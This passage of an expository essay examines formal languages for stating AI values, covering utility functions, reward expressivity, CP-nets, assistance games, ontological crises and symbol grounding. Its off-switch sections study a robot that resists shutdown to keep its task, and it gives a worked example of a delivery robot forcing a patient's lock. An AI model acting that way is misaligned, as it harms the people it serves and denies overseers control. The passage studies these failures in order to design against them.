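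Desirability therefore depends on beliefs as well as values. If the probabilities change to 0.3 for both, 0.5 for medicine only, 0.1 for privacy only and 0.1 for neither, m scores 6.25 and p scores 8.25. Privacy now ranks above medicine, although no utility has changed. The ranking changes because the two pieces of news no longer imply the same chance of having both. With the first set of probabilities, that chance was 40% given either one. Now it is 75% given that the prescription stayed private and 37.5% given that the medicine arrived.

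The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out when an ordering of propositions can come from some combination of probabilities and utilities. One condition is that if A and B can't both be true, "A or B" must rank between them, or level with both if they tie. His version doesn't need complete possible worlds, because it assumes that every proposition can be divided into more detailed ones. This suits a system that never has a complete description of anything.

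The Jeffrey-Bolker theorem leaves something important undetermined. Different combinations of probabilities and utilities can produce exactly the same ordering, as the four worlds of the pharmacy example illustrate:

| World | Probability (Ann) | Utility (Ann) | Probability (Ben) | Utility (Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.2 | 10 | 0.318 | 10 |
| medicine only | 0.3 | 4 | 0.297 | 6.42 |
| privacy only | 0.3 | 3 | 0.267 | 5.36 |
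| neither | 0.2 | 0 | 0.118 | 0 |

With four worlds, there are fifteen propositions that are true in at least one world, and Ann and Ben rank all fifteen in the same order. Ben's probability for each world is Ann's multiplied by 0.1u + 0.59, where u is her utility for that world. His utility is hers divided by the same factor, then rescaled so that the best world is again worth 10. A proposition with desirability d for Ann therefore has desirability 1.59d / (0.1d + 0.59) for Ben. This increases with d, so the order stays the same.

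Ben is more optimistic than Ann, but he gains less when he goes from medicine alone to both. Samet and Schmeidler prove that optimism and utility offset each other in this way in their own version of the theory. In Jeffrey and Bolker's version, the ordering determines the probabilities only if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. Samet and Schmeidler also show that a large enough set of orderings, one for each action the person might take, determines a single combination if the orderings are consistent with each other.

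The difference between Ann and Ben can affect what they do. Suppose someone offers them a coin toss between both and neither, and they agree that the coin is fair. The toss is worth 5 to each of them, so Ann prefers it to medicine only and Ben doesn't. A person who knew only how an AI ranked propositions could not always predict such choices, or tell whether the AI ranked something too highly because of a false belief or a bad value. If designers write the world model and the utility function separately, people can check and correct each one.

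### Infinitely many worlds

Infinitely many worlds create a different problem, because no formal language can express every ordering of them. Suppose there is one world for each whole number, and an ordering only has to sort them into good and bad. We can also number the expressions of any formal language. Call world n good exactly when expression n does not classify it as good. This ordering differs from expression 1 at world 1, from expression 2 at world 2 and so on, so no expression in the language describes it. There are more orderings than programs or formulas, just as there are more possible probabilities for a coin than programs to describe them.

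Ordinary programming languages can express every *computable* ordering if we let the program compare two worlds directly, but this leaves out some values that are easy to state. For example, someone might prefer every history in which researchers eventually find a cure for a disease to every history in which they never do. First-order logic can express the condition that a cure is eventually found as ∃t CureFound(t), but a program that reads an endless history day by day can never report that this condition is false, because the cure might still come on a later day.

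Hibbard avoids such cases by using only finite sets, which he thinks are adequate because the universe contains a finite amount of information. This is reasonable for the outcomes themselves, but less convenient for the models people use to describe them. NET-VISA, for example, represents earthquake locations with real numbers because that is simpler than using a grid.

Real numbers also allow orderings that are easy to write down but have no utility function. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard example in 1954. Let x be the share of patients who get their medicine and y the share of prescriptions that stay private, each a real number between 0 and 1. Suppose that any increase in x, however small, outweighs any loss in y, so y matters only when x is tied. This ordering is called *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words in the same way, by first letter, then second.

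Suppose a utility function u represented this ordering. For every x, u(x, 1) would have to be higher than u(x, 0), which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different values of x can't overlap, because a pair with a higher x always ranks higher. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1. But fractions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot, so no such utility function exists.

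Yet the ordering fits in a single formula. The pair (x, y) is better than (x′, y′) exactly when x > x′, or x = x′ and y > y′. Debreu's example therefore shows a limit of utility functions, not of formal languages. If we round both shares to whole percentages, a utility function works too, because 101x + y ranks the rounded pairs correctly.

### Priorities, fairness and expected utility

Designers may want strict priorities of this kind for safety rules. *Compilation of Propositional Weighted Bases* describes a language in which each formula's weight is the penalty for violating it, and an infinite weight makes the formula a hard constraint. This works well when outcomes are certain. But if a plan has any chance of breaking the constraint, its expected penalty is infinite, so a plan with a one-in-a-billion risk ties with a plan that is certain to break it.

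The designer could instead compare the risks first and look at other goals only if the risks are equal. This removes the tie, but the system will sacrifice everything else to halve a one-in-a-billion risk. Both designs violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. A large finite penalty satisfies the axiom, but then a large enough benefit can outweigh the rule.

The independence axiom excludes other rankings that many people would defend. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug for two equally sick patients, and thinks it equally good for either to get it. She may still think it better to toss a coin than to simply give the dose to one of them. If each outcome has utility 5, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5, so no utility function over these two outcomes can rank the toss higher. The economist Peter Diamond raised a problem of this kind in 1967.

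A common answer is that the doctor has described the outcomes too coarsely. If "this patient gets the dose after a fair toss" and "this patient gets the dose by favoritism" are separate outcomes, they can have different utilities, and her ranking obeys the axiom. But a utility function for an AI then has to cover how decisions are made as well as their results. If designers distinguish outcomes finely enough, they can fit almost any pattern of choices, and the axiom then rules out very little.

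*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that rational agents do not have to maximize expected utility. Even if this is wrong, designers can describe the doctor's preference exactly in a formal language that refers to lotteries, as long as they do not assume that the value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes.

### Rewards for one step at a time

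Reinforcement learning, a standard method for training AI systems to act, usually uses a narrower language. A *reward function* assigns a number to the current state and the action the system takes, and the system learns to maximize the total over time. In 2021 David Abel and colleagues proved that reward functions of this kind can't express some simple tasks.

Suppose a hospital robot alternates between two corridors. In each it can keep left or right, and its choice doesn't affect where it goes next. The staff don't mind which side it uses as long as it uses the same side in both corridors. Let L₁ and R₁ be the total rewards it collects for keeping left or right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ the totals for the second. To match what the staff want, L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂ must each be higher than both L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. No rewards can satisfy this, because the two acceptable totals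 and the two unacceptable totals both add up to L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂.

The robot's rewards have the same limitation as a list of weights on single facts. They only add up separate contributions, but the staff care about a combination of choices. The language of weighted formulas can express this preference with a single weight on "the robot keeps left in corridor 1 exactly when it keeps left in corridor 2".

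The designers can also keep the reward function and add memory to the state, so that the robot's reward in one corridor depends on which side it used in the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend *temporal logics*, which have operators such as "always" and "eventually", and *reward machines*, which track what has happened so far and change the rewards accordingly. Abel's group found efficient methods for checking whether a reward function can express a given task in a finite environment, and for constructing one if so. Designers can therefore find out before training whether they need a richer language.

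### When neither option is better

All the utility functions above assume complete preferences. Suppose the pharmacist can't rank medicine only against privacy only, and doesn't think they tie either. We can tell this apart from a tie by making one option slightly better. If the two options tie, medicine only with delivery an hour earlier must beat privacy only, but if they are *incomparable*, it may not. No utility function can represent incomparable options, because it gives each option a real number, and any two real numbers are either equal or one is higher.

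Several utility functions together can express every ordering of what is desirable, if one outcome counts as better only when all of them rank it higher. For example, one function might assign 4 to a world with only medicine and 3 to a world with only privacy, while another assigns them 3 and 4. If both functions assign 10 to a world with both and 0 to a world with neither, the world with both is best and the world with neither is worst, but the other two are incomparable.

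Hibbard objects that an agent with incomplete preferences may have no way to decide between two actions. But it can pick any option that no other option beats, or it can ask a person, which may be what its designers want. Such an agent could also make a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. It might swap early delivery of the medicine for privacy only, and then swap that for late delivery, because it doesn't consider either swap a change for the worse. It can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing any option that is worse than one of those. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard systems with preferences that no utility function can represent as a legitimate design target.

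CP-nets, or conditional preference networks, are a formal language suited to incomplete preferences. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) define a CP-net as a graph that looks like a Bayesian network. The designer draws an arrow from one variable to another if the first affects which value of the second the person prefers. Each variable has a table that ranks its values for each combination of values of the variables that point to it, all else being equal. In one example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and prefers white wine with fish soup but red with vegetable soup. These preferences rank all four dinners from best to worst: fish soup with white wine, fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, and vegetable soup with white.

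For the pharmacy, the designer can write that medicine is better than no medicine and privacy is better than no privacy, all else being equal. These two statements entail that having both is best and having neither is worst, but they don't rank medicine without privacy against privacy without medicine. Boutilier and colleagues point out that such statements do not commit anyone to a particular trade-off.

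CP-nets can't express the pharmacist's original ranking, which puts the world with only medicine above the world with only privacy. Each statement in a CP-net compares worlds that differ in one variable, so ranking worlds that differ in more than one requires a chain of single changes, each for the worse. A chain from only medicine to only privacy would have to pass through the world with both, which is better than only medicine, or the world with neither, which is worse than only privacy.

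*A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) studies a more general language that can express this ranking. Its statements can compare worlds that differ in several variables at once, or hold regardless of other variables, as in "medicine is better than no medicine, whatever happens to privacy". If there are finitely many worlds, this language can express every desirability ordering, complete or incomplete, at worst by listing pairs of worlds. The original claim is therefore true of preference statements, even without the assumption of completeness that utility functions require.

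But preference statements can form a circle, making A better than B and B better than A. Checking for such circles is very hard in the worst case, even if each statement compares worlds that differ in only one variable. Weighted formulas avoid this problem because they give each world one number, but they also rank worlds the designer never thought about. The designer faces the same choice with probabilities. Separate statements can leave questions open or contradict each other, while a Bayesian network determines every probability over its variables.

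The two languages also differ in which questions are easy to answer. To compare two worlds with weighted formulas, a computer adds up the weights of the formulas that are true in each. With a CP-net, it has to look for a chain of changes, which can be intractable even when the graph has no loops. If the graph has no loops and every combination of values is possible, the computer can find the best world by following the arrows and choosing the best value for each variable in turn. With weighted formulas, finding the best world is intractable in the worst case, even when no formula mentions more than two facts. An auditor who asks whether a system would give up privacy for medicine needs to compare two worlds, while a system choosing its own goal needs to find the best one.

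### Expressible and short

A language that can express every ordering may still need impractically long expressions for most of them. With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible worlds. N worlds can be ranked without ties in N! = N × (N − 1) × … × 1 ways, so telling all the rankings apart takes log₂(N!) bits, which is about 19.5 million bits for 1,048,576 worlds.

Whatever language we choose, a typical ranking takes up about 2.4 megabytes. As with tables of probabilities, there are far more rankings than short expressions, so fewer than one in a thousand of these rankings can be more than ten bits shorter. A computer can easily handle 2.4 megabytes, but a person would have to read millions of characters without any pattern. With 40 facts, a typical ranking takes about 42 trillion bits, or more than 5 terabytes.

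The rankings people describe in practice may be far from typical. For example, we can give the 20 facts weights that start at 524,288 and halve each time down to 1. Each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so these 20 lines rank more than a million worlds by strict priority among the facts. To allow for interactions between any two facts, a designer needs 190 more weights, one for each pair. A CP-net in which each preference depends on at most three other facts has at most 160 rows.

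But one language can need far more formulas than another to express the same ranking. Suppose a power station is safe, with utility 1, if at least one of its 20 backup systems works, and otherwise has utility 0. A single formula with "or" expresses this. Uckelman and colleagues prove that a designer who uses only "and", without "not", has to give a non-zero weight to every combination of one or more backups, which takes 1,048,575 formulas.

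CP-nets have a similar problem. Suppose a hospital wants a drug to pass each of 19 safety checks, and prefers to release the drug if it passes them all and hold it back otherwise. In the general language of Fargier and Mengin, this takes 39 statements: 19 for preferring that each check succeeds, one for releasing the drug if every check succeeds, and 19 for holding it back if a given check fails. In a CP-net, the preference about release depends on all 19 checks, so its table needs 2¹⁹ = 524,288 rows.

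Designers who write their utility functions as ordinary programs can avoid both explosions in length, because a program can read either kind of list and never needs to be much longer than the shorter one. But they lose the guarantees of a restricted language. A loop-free CP-net always has a best world that is easy to find, whereas no general method can even determine whether an arbitrary program will finish computing a utility.

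## Does being able to state any values help to state the right ones?

A language that can express every ordering of outcomes can also express the wrong ones, and its semantics don't determine which one is right. That information has to come from people, who have never thought about most of the possible worlds. Russell compares the designer to someone with three wishes from a genie, who always needs the third wish to undo the first two.

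### A precise goal with something missing

Suppose the pharmacy from the previous section gives its delivery robot the utilities 10 for delivering the medicine and keeping the prescription private, 4 for delivery only, 3 for privacy only and 0 for neither. The robot can ring the patient's bell, which delivers the medicine 90% of the time and protects her privacy 95% of the time. It can also force her lock and leave the package on the kitchen table, where no neighbor will see it, which achieves each goal 99% of the time. If the chances are independent, the expected utilities are

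ring the bell: 0.855 × 10 + 0.045 × 4 + 0.095 × 3 ≈ 9.02

force the lock: 0.9801 × 10 + 0.0099 × 4 + 0.0099 × 3 ≈ 9.87.

The robot forces the lock on the patient's door even though the program has no bug and the utility function means exactly what the pharmacist wrote. She left out the door because it never occurred to her that a delivery could damage it. Any fact missing from the list of weighted formulas has a weight of zero, so the robot will sacrifice it for the smallest gain in something on the list. She can add a weight for the lock, but the best plan may then be to break a window, if the list doesn't cover windows either.

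The same utilities give the robot a reason to resist staff who try to switch it off, because it can't deliver anything while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's version of this point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

A formal language does help auditors find such mistakes. Before the robot leaves the building, an auditor can ask for the best plan, see that it breaks a lock, and find that no formula mentions the lock. Preference statements that hold only "all else being equal" are also safer than weights here. "Medicine is better than no medicine, all else being equal" doesn't entail that medicine with a broken lock is better than no medicine with an intact one. But such statements protect the lock only if the world model includes locks, and the auditor still has to recognize a bad plan.

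### Putting the uncertainty inside the language

Russell's answer is to stop giving machines a fixed utility function. In an *assistance game*, the machine must maximize a utility function that only the person knows. The machine starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over utility functions, and treats what the person does and says as evidence. A probabilistic language can express this as easily as uncertainty about earthquakes. The program chooses the utility function's weights at random, and observations of the person make some weights more probable than others.

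Suppose the patient once left a spare key at the pharmacy, so the robot could let itself in. There is a 0.8 probability that she would welcome this, which makes it worth 5, and a 0.2 probability that she would consider it an intrusion, which makes it worth −10. Leaving without delivering is worth 0. The robot can also ask her first and do what she says:

let itself in: 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2

leave: 0

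ask first: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.

Asking is better because it keeps the benefit and avoids the intrusion. If interrupting her costs 0.5, asking is still worth 3.5. More generally, let p be the probability that she would welcome the action, g the gain if she would, l the loss if she wouldn't, and c the cost of asking. The robot should ask when

c < pg and c < (1 − p)l.

With these numbers, the robot should ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.95, leave when p is lower, and go in without asking when p is higher.

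Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a version of this for any distribution, assuming that asking has no downside. If the machine thinks its action could be good or bad for the person, and she decides rationally, it does strictly better by leaving its off switch alone and letting her decide. The result depends on the machine being able to learn from her. A robot that couldn't ask would behave exactly as if it were certain that going in was worth 2.

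### A wrong prior

The designers now have to choose a prior instead of a utility function, and they can get that wrong too. If they give the intrusion hypothesis a probability of 0.01, asking prevents an expected loss of only 0.1, which is less than the loss from asking, so the robot lets itself in. If they give it zero, or never think of it, no evidence can raise it, because updating multiplies the prior probability by another number and zero stays zero. Russell's claim that a machine playing an assistance game never leaves people worse off holds only under assumptions about what the prior includes and how it is biased. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the mathematics usually also requires the person to know the prior, and few patients know what a delivery robot assumes about them.

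Still, a prior is easier to get right than a fixed utility function. The prior only has to assign enough probability to the right values, whereas the utility function has to match them in every situation where the difference matters.

### A wrong model of people

The robot also needs a model of how people's behavior depends on what they want. Suppose the patient gives the wrong answer with probability e, perhaps because she is half asleep. As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains, the value of asking is then the gain from good actions that she approves minus the loss from bad ones that she approves by mistake. Ignoring the cost of interrupting her, this is

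0.8 × (1 − e) × 5 − 0.2 × e × 10 = 4 − 6e.

Going in without asking is worth 2, so asking is better only if e is below one third. Sometimes a machine is right not to defer to a person who errs often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that wrongly believes patients err half the time will ignore a patient whose answers are perfectly reliable. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports that when people are only partly rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences. Uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

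People's mistakes also distort what the machine learns. Russell points out that a machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. The usual correction is to assume that people choose better options more often, with the probability of a choice proportional to exp(βU), where U is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes aren't random noise. For example, people misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and their choices depend on the wording of the options.

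No amount of observation can distinguish a person with utility U and reliability β from one with utility −U and reliability −β, because both make exactly the same choices. The second person has the opposite preferences and reliably acts against them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve problems of this kind. They suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and memory, so that careful decisions count as better evidence of what people want than hasty ones.

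Much of what people value never shows in their behavior. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom, which most people have never had to show. We can predict it anyway, because a scorpion threatens other things people value, such as their health. He proposes that machines make such predictions with a causal Bayesian network, in which the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other outcomes. If flu is worth −100 and a vaccine lowers the risk of it from 20% to 5%, then being vaccinated is worth 15. A machine that recorded only "vaccinated: 15" would keep valuing the vaccine after the flu had died out. This is an argument for explicit structure, since a utility function records how much people want something but not why.

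All these problems also affect neural networks trained on human choices. Most such training assumes a model like exp(βU), and the networks have to generalize from the same limited behavior. In a formal system, people can at least find the line that states the assumption and dispute it.

Even with the right assumptions, playing an assistance game well is hard. With ten possible preferences, ten actions for the person and ten for the machine, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first provably efficient learning methods for repeated assistance games. In the long run, the person and machine earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share, unless a widely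 held conjecture about computation is false. The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm too, and the machine to see the reward after every round, but real patients don't follow such an algorithm with a delivery robot or show it a reward each round.

### When a better world model replaces the old one

A utility function is defined in terms of a world model, and an AI that learns will eventually have reason to adopt a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and its goal would then have no meaning.

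De Blanc's proposal is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one, and then apply the old utility function. In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five. A program searches for translations in both directions that let each model simulate the other as well as possible: translate a state, predict the effect of moving left or right, translate back, and compare. The best translation in ten runs was:

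| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The agent therefore goes to the new right end, as most people would want. But the ends are easy to match, because the agent can detect when it is at one. If its goal had been the third of the four places, the same translation would give the new fourth place a utility of 1 and the middle place a utility of about 0.5. Whether that is correct depends on why anyone wanted the agent in the third place, and neither model includes that reason. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

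Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that the problem comes from defining utility on complete physical worlds. He would define desirability directly on propositions, as Jeffrey and Bolker's theory allows. A proposition about a table can then be valued as directly as one about quarks, and an agent that learns about quarks can add new propositions without first rebuilding the old ones.

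Demski's approach also handles some goals that no program can compute from a complete history, like the previous section's goal of eventually finding a cure. Suppose pushing a button on any day is worth 10 and never pushing it is worth −10. An agent can track the probability that it will ever push the button. If it starts with a probability of ½ for never, ¼ for the first day, ⅛ for the second and so on, the probability of a push falls from ½ to ⅓ after one day without a push and to ⅕ after two. The expected value falls from 0 to about −3.3 and then to −6. The agent can calculate these values without ever evaluating a whole history.

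Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the mathematics of AI safety, agreed in a review of the essay that the ontology problem is real, but thought Demski had offered only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their desirability, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. She also thought designers could keep utility functions by defining them over people and other large-scale things, and letting the agent learn finer physics as a more detailed account of how those things behave. She gave a case where Demski's method fails. If the button is pushed when a randomly chosen program stops, no computer can calculate the probability that the button is ever pushed.

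Demski replied that people don't keep to one set of large-scale concepts. They value things in economic terms and in quite different terms, and reconciling these may take endless philosophical work. Kosoy regards such changes as facts about people for the machine to learn, and thinks no theory of rationality has to predict them.

They agree that values should be defined in terms of things like people and tables instead of particles. Values then lose their definitions less often, since a new theory of physics seldom changes what counts as a table. This doesn't help when the large-scale concept itself becomes unclear, as "person" might. Learned objectives face the same difficulty, because further training can change the internal representations they depend on. With a formal language, designers can at least see that a symbol has lost its definition and inspect whatever translation replaces it.

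### Are preferences the right thing to state?

The discussion so far has assumed that the patient has preferences and the robot must find them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are basic. A preference only orders two options, and people construct it from reasons, often using concepts such as honesty, health or helpfulness that both describe and evaluate. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure life without political freedom may have strong reasons for each and not rank either above the other. They therefore model decisions in three stages: evaluate the options under each concept, combine the evaluations where possible, and then choose. They also want AI systems to follow standards that the affected people have agreed on for a particular role, such as assistant, rather than anyone's preferences.

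This criticism applies at least as much to neural networks, since the standard way of training them on human feedback reduces people's judgments to a single reward. A formal language can represent the three stages separately. But somebody has to define the concepts, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that deciding whether an action is helpful involves working out what the other person is trying to do. Language models may have the advantage here, since they seem to have learned a lot about how people use words like "helpful". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building that knowledge into a more structured model.

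Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that a complete ordering of outcomes may be the wrong target even for someone who knows all the relevant reasons. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. One of them concerns choices like these, where the numbers are invented and higher welfare is better:

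- A: 1,000 people with welfare 100
- B: the same 1,000 people with welfare 101, and a million more with welfare 1
- C: 1,001,000 people with welfare 2
- D: 1,001,000 people with welfare 3

B seems at least as good as A, because everyone in A gains and the extra lives are worth living. C seems at least as good as B, because it is equal and a million people gain (if a million isn't enough, we can add more). D is better than C, because everyone is better off. But many people think that a population with excellent lives, like A, is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living, like D. These four judgments form a circle, so no complete and transitive ordering can be consistent with all four.

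Eckersley thinks this matters for systems that exist or soon will, such as software that allocates doctors' time and so trades the length of some lives against the quality of others. He proposes that a system either leave some comparisons open or assign probabilities to different orderings. If it leaves comparisons open, it has to leave at least two open, because any three of the judgments above entail an answer to the remaining comparison. If it assigns probabilities, every ordering still violates at least one of the four judgments, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle of n judgments, at least one must be 1/n or more.

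Some philosophers reply by giving up one of the judgments and accepting that enough barely worthwhile lives can outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones. Eckersley thinks it is irresponsible to build any such answer into a machine while people disagree so much.

Eckersley points out that learning the ordering from people doesn't avoid the theorem, because their answers to pairwise questions will contain the same circle. A neural network that gives every outcome a single number has to break the circle somewhere, and its designers may never find out where. Preference statements in a formal language can instead leave some comparisons open. The theorem therefore counts against utility functions, whether people write them or networks learn them, but not against formal languages in general.

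It also causes trouble for assistance games. The patient knows whether she wants a robot in her kitchen, so asking her is enough. But someone choosing between A and D may have no settled answer, and a machine that assumes every reply comes from a complete utility function will treat a hesitant guess as evidence of one. Eckersley lists things a machine could do when it can't rank its options, including doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, but concedes that none is ideal.

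## Do the symbols refer to what their names suggest?

Every way of stating values relies on symbols, whether it uses a utility function, a set of preference statements or a prior over both. A rule that ranks private deliveries above exposed ones protects a patient only if the symbol *private* is true when her prescription really is private. Formal semantics can't ensure this, because the same conclusions follow from the same premises whatever the basic symbols stand for.

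### Renaming the symbols

In 1976 Drew McDermott, who later urged AI researchers to adopt Tarski's semantics, complained that they were fooling themselves with the names they gave their symbols. He was thinking of programs that stored facts such as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) and supposedly knew something about happiness. *Truly Part of You*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, quotes McDermott's proposed test, which is to give the important symbols meaningless names and see whether you still admire the program. IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073) is much less impressive. Yudkowsky would replace every name, and points out that deleted names "don't grow back".

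We can try this on the hospital program that rejected amoxicillin for Ann:

1. ∀p, d, c (G1(p, c) ∧ G2(d, c) → ¬G3(d, p))
2. G1(G4, G5)
3. G2(G6, G5)

The program still derives ¬G3(G6, G4), but these lines no longer have an obvious connection to medicine. G4 could be a gambler, G5 a company that has banned him, and G6 one of its casinos. G3 could mean that a casino admits a person. All three premises and the conclusion are true under this reading too.

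The test shows that names play no part in inference, so they are not a good reason to trust the program. It doesn't show that symbols without names are always meaningless. If we renamed everything in the one-page rules of chess, a chess player would soon recognize the game, because few other things have that structure. Adding facts about how penicillins are made would likewise rule out the casino. Renaming also doesn't change how symbols are connected to the world. If a program sets *alarm* to true whenever a bell rings, it will do the same after we rename the symbol G1073.

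### Meanings that depend on people

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the more general difficulty the *symbol grounding problem*. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts that he asked how the meanings of a formal system's symbols could belong to the system itself instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where looking up a word leads only to more Chinese words.

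Harnad built on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, an imaginary room in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Searle aimed his argument at every kind of computer program, including neural networks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Harnad aimed his only at symbolic AI and thought the problem was solvable. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad proposed that a system first learn to tell sensory inputs apart and sort them into categories. These categories would ground a basic set of symbols, and the system could build other symbols by combining these. For example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

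Harnad's question of how a system could acquire meaning is harder than the one an auditor has to answer. For safety, it is enough that a symbol reliably corresponds to the right thing, even if its meaning comes entirely from people. A nurse can rely on a thermometer that understands nothing, as long as its reading follows the patient's temperature. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) notes that the traditional version of Harnad's question assumes that the system's central part only manipulates syntax. Anyone who accepts that assumption can conclude in advance that any engineer who tries to give the system meaning will fail.

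### One theory, many interpretations

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that writing more sentences can't determine what the symbols refer to. Suppose that a knowledge base describes two houses, H1 and H2, and that the alarm is ringing only in the first. Alarm(H1) is true and Alarm(H2) is false. Now let H1 refer to the second house and H2 to the first, and let Alarm(x) mean that the alarm is ringing in the house other than x. Alarm(H1) is still true and Alarm(H2) is still false.

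The same trick works for any theory. We can shuffle the objects in the world, let each name refer to the object that replaces its old one, and adjust every relation to match. Every sentence, including those with quantifiers, then keeps its truth value. With ten named houses, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to do this. PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* gives an example in which "cat" might turn out to apply to cherries.

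In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) argued that our theories and observations together don't determine what we mean by "set". He relied on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which implies that any first-order theory with an infinite interpretation also has one whose objects can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds even for a theory of sets that proves the real numbers can't be numbered this way. Putnam then imagined that scientists had the correct value of every measurable quantity at every point in space and time with rational coordinates. Some unintended interpretation would still agree with all their measurements.

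That result matters less for a robot than for the philosophy of mathematics. The smaller interpretation can keep the original relations and leave out some objects, so "bath" still applies only to baths. Shuffling the objects is more worrying, because it changes what ordinary words refer to. Many philosophers reply that causes prevent this. On their view, *alarm* refers to alarms because ringing alarms cause the symbol to become true. Putnam answered that a theory of causation is just more theory, and that we can reinterpret the word "cause" too. His critics think this begs the question, because causation itself fixes the reference, whatever anyone says about it. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Bas van Fraassen points out that the argument has to assume that the permitted constraints don't fix what a word refers to.

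Even if Putnam is right, his argument applies to English as much as to logic, so it is no reason to prefer a language model to a knowledge base. He rejected the conclusion that our words refer to nothing in particular, and used the argument against a philosophical view that he thought led to it. For an engineer, the lesson is that adding more sentences can't make up for a missing connection between a symbol and the world.

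### Putting the sensors in the model

*How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) notes that a robot's sensors can provide a causal connection between its symbols and the world. A probabilistic language lets the designer describe this connection. For the care robot, she can give a distribution for the thermometer's reading R given the water's true temperature T. The model then makes predictions that could turn out wrong. If T followed the room's humidity instead, the readings would soon stop matching the predictions.

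Open-universe models, such as those written in BLOG, extend this to objects that nobody has listed. In the radar model in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, an unknown number of aircraft move through the sky and produce blips, but some blips are false and some aircraft go undetected. Suppose that an aircraft is on a certain path with probability 0.01. If it is there, each sweep of the radar shows a blip at the predicted place with probability 0.9, and if it isn't, a false blip appears there with probability 0.05. Each blip then multiplies the odds of an aircraft by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18:

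| Blips in a row | Odds of an aircraft | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0101 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 3.27 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 58.9 | 0.98 |

Nobody entered this aircraft into the program. The objects in such a model are only numbered tokens, and BLOG's inference program treats worlds that differ only in the numbering as the same world. Renumbering the tokens doesn't change the result, because the program identifies an aircraft by its path and its blips.

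Such a model may still not determine what produced the blips. A flock of geese on the same path might look the same on the radar, and the program would count it as an aircraft. The designer can add geese to the model and describe how they fly, but she has to think of them first. The program infers the number of aircraft using her assumption that the sky contains them. The article reported in 2015 that little was known about how to make programs invent new relations and functions with a reasonable amount of computation.

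Sensors can also be wrong in ways that their readings don't reveal. Suppose the bath thermometer always reads two degrees low, although its model allows an error of only half a degree. Water at 44 degrees gives a reading of 42, which the controller accepts, so the robot lets the patient into a bath that is too hot. Every reading fits the model, but the robot's estimate of T is always about two degrees too low. Comparing the thermometer with a good one would expose the fault, but comparing it with one from the same faulty batch might not. In general, if two interpretations predict the same observations, those observations can't show which is right.

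### When a neural network learns the symbols

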